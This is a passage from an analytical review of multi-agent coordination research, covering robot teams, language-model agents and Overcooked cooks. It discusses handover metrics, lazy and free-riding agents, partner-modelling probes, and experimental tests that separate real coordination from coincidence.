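Throughput did not grow in proportion to the number of robots. With the parked-data policy, it fell when the group grew from 10 to 20, and even with 40 robots the researchers saw only slight improvements. Robots met head-on and got stuck, took blocks that others were already pushing, and sometimes pushed one another into the hole.

Part of the shortfall came from a lack of practice in crowds. A policy trained among 20 parked robots did better than one trained among 10 when the group had 20 robots, but worse when it had 10. Tripling the data also helped the policy trained among parked robots in the larger group. The examples of getting out of trouble made little difference with 10 robots but were essential with 20. Training among parked robots seems to have helped less in dense crowds, since a policy trained without them did about as well in a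 group of 20.

But blocking can't explain the whole shortfall, because there were only 28 blocks. In a group of 40, at least 12 robots had nothing to push even at the start, and each delivery left fewer blocks. Balch's two foraging robots ran short of objects in the same way. A fairer test would replace delivered blocks or give larger groups more of them.

The experiment is evidence about interference but not about roles, because the researchers deliberately chose a task that any one of the robots could do alone.

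### Training each robot against its partner's policy

In Matsumoto and colleagues' moving examples, the driven robot's partners ran an older policy than the one the examples went on to train. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Robots that Collaborate*, tried to give each robot practice with the partner it would really have. They worked with two mobile robots, each with two arms, on household jobs such as spreading a tablecloth and collecting laundry. Their method, Sequential Asymmetric Imitation, also needs only one operator, who drives one robot at a time:

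1. The operator drives Robot A while a person takes the partner's place and goes along with whatever it does. Robot A's network learns from 56 such demonstrations, with the person's appearance disguised in the images.
2. Robot A runs its learned policy, which the researchers freeze, and the operator drives Robot B. The researchers vary Robot A's speed and timing, so that Robot B's 80 demonstrations include waiting for a partner that is late.
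3. Both robots run their policies together. When they are about to fail, the operator takes over Robot A and corrects it. Robot A's network then trains again on its first demonstrations and 24 runs with corrections.

The third step is needed because the first two prepare the robots unequally. Robot B has practised with the real Robot A, including its mistakes. Robot A has practised only with a helpful person who adapted to it, so it pulls too early or carries on when Robot B falls behind. The earlier robots in Aina and Ha's one-at-a-time training had a similar problem. The correction changes Robot A after Robot B has finished learning, but it mostly makes Robot A slower and more likely to wait, which Robot B should handle easily.

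Of the four jobs, laundry collection is the most like the shared kitchen. The robots had to enter the same area, approach the laundry without blocking each other, and collect and deliver it in a workable order. Qiu and colleagues tested each training method in 30 attempts. "In step" is the share of checkpoints that both robots completed on time without disrupting the task. "Yielding" is the share of occasions when a robot slowed, waited or made way as its partner needed.

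| Training | Success | In step | Yielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each robot trained separately | 50.0% | 51.7% | 31.7% |
| Robot B trained against Robot A | 63.3% | 68.3% | 48.3% |
| The same, then Robot A corrected | 70.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

Every method used 80 demonstrations per robot, so the gains don't come from extra data. In the laundry task, the methods succeeded 15, 19 and 21 times out of 30, and the difference of two between the last two could easily be chance. Over all four jobs, they succeeded 45, 62 and 74 times out of 120. These totals are good evidence that the whole method works better than separate training, but they leave some doubt about how much the corrections improve the success rate.

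The corrections had a clearer effect on yielding, which rose from 29 to 43 of the 60 occasions in the laundry task. People scored these occasions by hand, and a second scorer agreed with the scores for 93.4% of a sample. In the tablecloth task, the researchers also deliberately paused Robot B. A separately trained Robot A kept pulling until Robot B lost its grip, while the corrected Robot A slowed down, waited and then carried on.

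The robots exchanged no messages, but a shared camera above the workspace let each observe more of its partner than its own cameras showed. They learned to wait from an operator's demonstrations rather than working out for themselves who should wait, and the order of training decided which robot was A and which was B. Qiu and colleagues warn that too many corrections could make a robot wait unnecessarily.

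### Systems with explicit coordination

Robots that exchange information can do better when the connection is good. Qiu and colleagues also trained a joint policy for both robots, which succeeded in 66.7% of attempts to carry a painting, compared with 56.7% for their own method. When they delayed the messages by a tenth of a second and dropped 10% of them, the joint policy's success rate fell to 43.3%. These figures are rough because each comes from only 30 attempts.

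Letting robots exchange messages doesn't help much without rules for how to communicate. In *RoboTalk*, Benhamou Goldfajn, Nakamura and colleagues (2026) had language models control two robots in a simulated kitchen, where only one robot at a time could use the fridge or the coffee machine. Under the full set of rules, a leader proposes a division of work and the follower confirms it before either acts. A robot at the fridge has to move away before its partner can come in, and a robot that depends on its partner's work waits for an agreed keyword. On ten test tasks, Gemini 3 Flash finished without error 5% of the time with no messages, 8% with messages but no guidance, and 72% with the full rules. A much smaller model reached 77% on the same tasks after training on demonstrations of the rules. Even with an agreed plan, the robots didn't always share the physical work, and in some successful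 runs one did all of it while the other kept clear.

*RoboBallet* (Lai, Go and colleagues, 2025) uses a single network, rather than separate agents, to move every robot arm in a shared work cell. The network learned by reinforcement in random simulated layouts. It can direct up to eight arms among 40 target positions, and it learns which arm should go to which target, since any arm may take any of them. With 20 targets and the best arm placements the researchers could find, the average time fell from about 7.5 seconds with four arms to 4.5 with eight. This is a 40% reduction, although the paper reports it as 60%, and it is about as much as one could hope for, since the busiest arm goes from five targets to three. Four real arms have carried out movements that the network planned. The division of work is learned, but one network with information about every arm makes all the choices, so the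 experiment does not involve negotiation between arms.

### Robot fleets in service

The largest groups of working robots are in warehouses, where a central system assigns their tasks. Amazon had deployed a million robots by July 2025 (Francis, 2025, *Amazon marks deployment of 1 millionth robot*). According to *DeepFleet* (Amazon Robotics, 2025), a central coordinator issues the tasks, and each robot carries shelves or packages from one place to another. A division of labour in such a warehouse is therefore not evidence that roles emerged among the robots.

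Their traffic is more relevant, because hundreds of robots on one floor produce congestion and deadlocks that nobody planned. The DeepFleet models are networks trained on records of past movements to forecast this traffic. Amazon Robotics tested four designs on a week of records from seven floors that it had kept out of the training data. Each design predicted the next 60 seconds. One measure was the share of travel time that robots lose because of other robots, calculated by comparison with robots that can pass through each other, as in Rosenfeld and colleagues' simulations.

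The best model predicts each robot's next move from its recent history and its surroundings, including the 30 nearest robots. Its forecast of lost travel time was off by 3.4%, which would be about 0.7 percentage points if robots really lost 20% of their travel time. A model nine times as large, which treats the whole floor as an image, was off by 187%. Congestion on these floors seems to build up mostly from local encounters, and a model can predict it without using the whole floor as input. But the models imitate robots that are following a central system's instructions, and their input includes each robot's destination.

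Amazon Robotics intends the DeepFleet models for forecasting congestion, choosing routes and rescheduling work. Amazon says they improve the fleet's travel time by 10%, though Francis reports this as an expected figure. The DeepFleet paper measures the accuracy of forecasts, not deliveries. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay, another Amazon system for robots that share a space, in October 2025. Blue Jay coordinated several robotic arms, and Amazon had stopped using it in its operations by late February 2026.

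## What observed coordination does and does not show

Suppose two cooks in a game deliver twelve soups and never collide. Each may be changing its plan in response to what the other does. But two cooks with fixed routines could get the same result if the routines happened to fit, for instance if both always walked clockwise. The kitchen could also keep them apart, as the barrier in the Forced Coordination layout does, or one cook could be making all the soups while the other stands in a corner.

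The difference matters once the partner or the kitchen changes, because a fixed clockwise routine will fail with a partner who walks anticlockwise. Even a high cross-play score doesn't prove that two agents are coordinating, since a cook that makes every soup alone can score well with any partner who stays out of the way.

### Counting useful handovers

One approach is to look for moments when one cook uses what the other has done. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, describe each action by its preconditions, which have to be true before a player can do it, and its effects, which it makes true. Two actions by different players are interdependent if

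effects of the giver's action ⊆ preconditions of the receiver's later action

Suppose a cook in Counter Circuit puts an onion on the central counter at step 40, and the partner picks it up at step 46. The pickup requires an onion on the counter, which is the effect of the first cook's action, so the two actions are interdependent. To count as constructive, the handover must also contribute to the goal, which it does here because the onion goes into a soup that the partner serves. The giver also must not get the onion back in the same state, and the receiver must not have held it before. If the partner had put the onion back down for the first cook to collect, the handover would not count.

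Biswas and colleagues tested agents from Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), COLE, MEP and HSP, four methods that train an agent with varied partners. In Counter Circuit, the agents played with a scripted partner that put onions on the central counter for them to cook and serve. The COLE agent averaged 0.6 constructive handovers per game, compared with 4.4 when both cooks followed this strategy, and ignored 89% of the partner's offers. It still scored 36 points, or nearly two soups. Those soups needed more than five onions, so the agent must have fetched most of them itself. For the MEP agent, the paper gives both 0.83 and 1.83 handovers, but both are far below the 6.6 possible. The HSP and FCP agents accepted no offers, and their teams delivered no soup.

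The researchers also recruited 36 students to play with the agents. The table gives averages per game. "Ignored" is the share of the students' offers that the agent did not take up.

| Agent | Counter Circuit: points | Handovers | Ignored | Forced Coordination: points | Handovers | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76 | 1.9 | 70% | 57 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50 | 0.9 | 82% | 44 | 8.7 | 40% |
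| HSP | 41 | 1.4 | 81% | 61 | 12.1 | 41% |
| FCP | 23 | 1.0 | 98% | 35 | 7.1 | 37% |

Points and constructive handovers correlated at 0.81 in Forced Coordination but only 0.19 in Counter Circuit. The layout largely explains the higher figure. In Forced Coordination, three onions and a dish have to cross the barrier for every soup. With each soup worth 20 points, the averages in the table work out to almost exactly four handovers per soup. In Counter Circuit, where cooks can work alone, every agent's team averaged less than one handover per soup.

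Pairs with similar scores can also work together differently. When each agent played with a copy of itself in Counter Circuit, COLE and HSP both scored 120, but the COLE pair made 10.2 constructive handovers and the HSP pair 1.8.

The count is better evidence of dependence than of adjustment. A cook that picks up any onion it finds on the counter would score highly without paying attention to its partner, while two cooks who make separate soups and carefully step aside for each other would score zero. The share of ignored offers is also hard to interpret on its own, because a cook who puts an onion down to free a hand appears to be making an offer. Even in Forced Coordination, where the agents had no other supply, they left more than a third of the offers unused.

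In a preliminary experiment, Biswas and colleagues added a bonus for constructive handovers to the training reward. The agents made more of these handovers but earned about the same task reward, so extra handovers don't necessarily lead to more soups.

### Roles in one game and separate work in another

In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault compared teams across three games. Their agents were small language models that chose short jobs, such as "pick up an onion", from a menu, while ordinary code worked out the moves. The agents in a team used the same frozen model, but each had its own adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights.

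Training compared several games played by the same team. If R is the team's score in one game, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the batch, every agent's choices in that game received the same credit:

A = (R − μ) / σ

Training made choices from games with above-average rewards more likely and choices from games with below-average rewards less likely. Each agent's adapter learned only from that agent's own choices, but the reward did not favour different roles.

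In Cleanup, seven agents share a river and an orchard where apples grow only while the river is clean enough. Eating an apple adds to the team's score, whereas cleaning helps only by letting more apples grow. After training, three agents ate apples, three cleaned the river and ate nothing, and one hardly moved. This is a real division of labour, because the eaters depend on the cleaners for a steady supply of apples. However, Mao and Perrault checked the roles in only one training run. The three eaters have 57 to 60 apples each, about 175 together, but the team averaged 93 per game, so the individual counts may cover more than one game.

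The private adapters made a large difference in two of the three games:

| Game | Private adapters | One shared adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup (apples) | 93.3 | 0.1 |
| Overcooked, Asymmetric Advantages (soups) | 6.8 | 2.3 |
| Commons Harvest (apples) | 95.7 | 90.4 |

With a shared adapter, one agent's experience of cleaning and another's experience of eating changed the same weights. The team's score in Cleanup occasionally rose to about 55 apples during training, then fell back as the agents all drifted towards the same behaviour. With private adapters, small chance differences between agents could accumulate, as they do between separate learners in the role game. The example prompts include each agent's number, so a shared adapter could in principle have learned a role for each number, as Fu and colleagues' labelled agents did on their narrow bridge. The experiment therefore shows that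 this training didn't produce separate roles, but not that one adapter can't hold several.

Private adapters alone did not produce stable roles. When the agents wrote their actions freely instead of picking from the menu, all seven ate apples, and the one that ate the most changed from game to game.

#### The solo test and the supposedly idle cook

The same training method did not produce clear teamwork in Asymmetric Advantages, where either cook can make a whole soup alone. Mao and Perrault describe the trained pair as one worker and one idler. Loading onions made up about 69% of one cook's choices, and that cook also did all the later steps. Waiting made up 72% of the other's choices, and neither cook passed anything over a counter.

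The researchers then had each trained cook work alone in the same kitchen. Both had learned the whole job, since one delivered four soups and the other delivered two. Together they averaged 6.8. If one had really been idle, the pair should have delivered about four, so the second cook's presence accounts for nearly three soups, or about 40% of the total. Two cooks working separately at their solo rates would deliver six, so the pair needed little or no cooperation to average 6.8.

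The 72% figure is also a share of the cook's choices, not of its time. If a wait lasted one step and the cook's other choices averaged three, it would spend only 46% of its time waiting. The lack of counter handovers does not rule out cooperation, because both cooks can reach the pots and one could fill a pot for the other to serve from. The evidence better fits two cooks working mostly in parallel, with one more productive than the other, than one cook doing everything.

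In Forced Coordination, which served as a control, the trained pair delivered 7.6 soups together and each cook delivered none alone. Because the barrier makes handovers unavoidable, the deliveries prove that the agents handed items over, but the solo scores add little evidence. As in the experiments with students, the control shows that the cooks depended on each other, but not whether either would respond if the other changed its behaviour.

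### Idle agents: making room or leaving the work to others

An agent that does no work may still be helping. Some of Aina and Ha's tunnel robots seem to have learned to rest because the tunnel had no room for them. But an agent trained on a shared reward can also be idle because it never learned to do its part.

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) named this the "lazy agent" problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. They give the example of two football players who learn from the number of goals their team scores. Once one becomes the better scorer, the team does worse on average when the other shoots, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting and never improves.

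Sunehag and colleagues' main remedy was value decomposition, which here splits the estimate of the team's future reward into one part for each agent:

Q ≈ Q₁ + Q₂

Each part depends only on what that agent has observed and done, so the agent is less likely to receive credit or blame for something its partner did out of sight. The agents also shared network weights, so whatever one learned, the other learned too. Where a job needed specialised roles, each agent's input included a label. Mao and Perrault's private adapters involve the opposite trade-off, because weights that let one agent become a cleaner can also let another become lazy.

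A team's results may not show that one of its agents is lazy. *Learning Independently from Causality in Multi-Agent Environments* (2023) describes a simulated warehouse episode that the team completed even though one of the independently trained agents carried almost no boxes. Such an agent would be a poor addition to a new team.

#### When resting pays

An agent that could do the work may also rest because working carries a penalty. Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, illustrate this with a game in which two agents each receive 1 if at least one of them works, and any agent that works loses 0.4. An agent that works therefore gets 0.6 whatever its partner does, while an agent that rests gets 1 if its partner works and nothing otherwise. Each agent does best by doing the opposite of its partner, so a pair can settle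 into having one worker and one free-rider. This is efficient in this game, since the agents get 1.6 in total with one worker and 1.2 with two. But when free-riders from two different pairs meet, neither works.

The same pattern appeared in a simplified Overcooked kitchen, where both cooks shared the reward for handling onions but each lost 0.2 points for moving and 2 for a collision. In all 30 training runs with ordinary PPO, one cook learned to avoid moving. This showed up in cross-play, where two such cooks from different runs did badly together.

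Qu and colleagues' alternative method trains each agent with an imagined partner that tries to lower the agent's score but can't depart too far from the real partner's behaviour. In the simple game, this amounts to valuing an uncertain payoff u at

−(1/τ) ln E[exp(−τu)]

where E is the average over what the partner might do, and a larger τ makes the agent more cautious. Suppose the partner works 90% of the time. Resting then earns 0.9 on average, which beats the certain 0.6 from working. With τ = 10, resting is worth only 0.23, so the agent works. In the kitchen, both cooks worked after this training, and they scored higher even with their training partners. The idle cooks under ordinary training were therefore not resting because the kitchen had no room for a second worker.

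#### Telling the explanations apart

Removing the busy agent, as Aguilar and colleagues did with their fire ants, shows whether the idle one can work. But if it then starts working, the test doesn't show whether it was idle because of crowding or because its partner was already doing the work.

Reducing the crowding while keeping the busy partner can help show whether an idle agent is staying out of the way or free-riding. Researchers could widen the aisle, add a pot or, in a simulation, let the agents pass through each other. An agent that was staying out of the way should then start working, while a free-rider should stay idle. However, the agent has never seen the new layout and may stay idle because it hasn't learned to work in it. Training new agents in the roomier layout avoids this problem, but it tests what causes idleness to develop rather than what the original agent responds to.

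In *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023), agents collected food and water on a large map. Teams of two and four split the two jobs, but in a team of nine, two agents drifted to a central area where they earned nothing for the team. The others got in each other's way even though the map was big enough to avoid it, which suggests that the agents had trouble learning to spread out.

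Making the idle agent work would show whether resting prevents jams in Aina and Ha's tunnel. The same test can be used on idleness that has nothing to do with crowding or laziness. In Mao and Perrault's third game, Commons Harvest, apples grow back on a patch only if the agents leave at least one there. Untrained agents destroyed all six patches by about step 200. After training, about two agents harvested while the rest waited, and two or three patches survived to the end. The team's score rose from 77 to 98 apples, so the waiting probably helped, but making the waiting agents harvest would show how much.

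### When an agent can be said to yield or show initiative

An agent yields if it makes way because of its partner and would have carried on had the partner been absent. Seeing it stop is not enough to show this, since it might stop at that point in every game. Qiu and colleagues came closer to testing this when they paused one robot during the tablecloth task and the corrected partner slowed down and waited. If a coding agent wrote the program, researchers can also read the rule for giving way. Neither kind of evidence requires the agent to have intentions.

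"Initiative" is a stronger claim. It suggests at least that an agent chose between goals that were open to it and that its choice affected what the others did. Kamthan (2025), in *Learning to Lead Themselves*, writes that "agents exhibited initiative" after training three simulated drones to cover three landmarks. The drones kept apart from one another and covered all the landmarks in 91% of episodes. But the reward paid for exactly this:

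R = −Σⱼ minᵢ ‖pᵢ − lⱼ‖²

For each landmark, the team's penalty is the squared distance to the nearest drone. With three drones and three landmarks, the total penalty is zero only if each landmark has a different drone on it. The drones' spacing therefore shows that they learned what the reward encouraged, but not how they decided where to go.

The landmarks were also fixed and each drone had its own network, so a drone could have learned to fly to one particular place regardless of the others. In some failures two drones competed for the same landmark, which counts somewhat against this explanation because drones with separate fixed destinations would not compete. A better test would be to hold one drone over another's usual landmark. If the second drone adjusts to the others, it should go to the landmark left uncovered. Kamthan did not try this or replace any of the drones.

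The 91% figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. It comes from runs of 100 episodes, yet Kamthan writes that in a longer run the drones acted almost randomly for the first 200 episodes. Kamthan acknowledges that the drones neither plan far ahead nor reason about one another's beliefs.

### What an agent's memory contains about its partner

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, examined the network's internals as well as its behaviour. They trained an Overcooked agent with memory to work with partners that differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and served soup. The agent wasn't told these speeds or rewarded for learning them, but it could use an extra action to choose which of the two subtasks its partner worked on.

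To find out what the agent remembered, the researchers used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a fact from a network's internal activity. At the start of a game, the probes predicted the partner's speeds no better than probes trained on random numbers. Their accuracy rose as the game went on, even though the agent had not met these partners in training. Accuracy was much lower when the agent had no control over its partner's subtask, even lower than for an agent trained with only one partner.

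A probe can find information that the network never uses, so behavioural tests matter too. In one test, researchers swapped the partner's strengths halfway through a game. Output dropped, then recovered as the agent moved the partner to the subtask the partner could now do faster. Agents could make this kind of adjustment without seeing their partner. In a separate experiment, agents that could observe only their own square averaged 9.4 soups with new partners, compared with 1.1 for agents without memory.

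Together, the probes and the swap are much stronger evidence of adjustment than spacing or a high score. But they don't show that roles emerge without anyone assigning them, because in the main experiments the partner did whatever subtask the agent chose for it. The researchers also found that an agent that was too fast learned a policy that did not depend on its partner. A capable agent may therefore do well in a team without learning anything about its teammates.

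A more direct test would be to give the agent its memory from a game with the opposite kind of partner. If it then assigned the wrong subtask, it must have been using the stored information to choose. Mon-Williams and colleagues propose a related experiment, in which an agent starts a game with its memory from an earlier one. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes similar methods for teams of language models, which replace or suppress one agent's message and measure how the others' later decisions change.

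### Tests for coordination

Each test below rules out only one explanation, and only if it has the result shown.

| Test | Result | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Run each agent alone | The team produces much more than its best member does alone | One agent is doing everything |
| Replace the partner with one from another training run | Output stays well above what either agent produces alone | The agent's habits fit only its training partner |
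| Pause, slow or redirect the partner during a game | The agent changes its own moves to suit | The agent follows a fixed routine |
| Open up a layout that kept the agents apart | The agents now meet but still rarely block each other | The layout alone prevented blocking |
| Remove the busy agent | The idle agent starts working | The idle agent never learned the job |
| Reduce crowding but keep the busy agent | The idle agent starts working | The agent rests however much room there is |
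| Make the idle agent work | Output falls | The idleness was costing the team output |
| Swap in a memory of a different partner | The agent acts as if it had that partner | The agent stores information about partners but does not use it |
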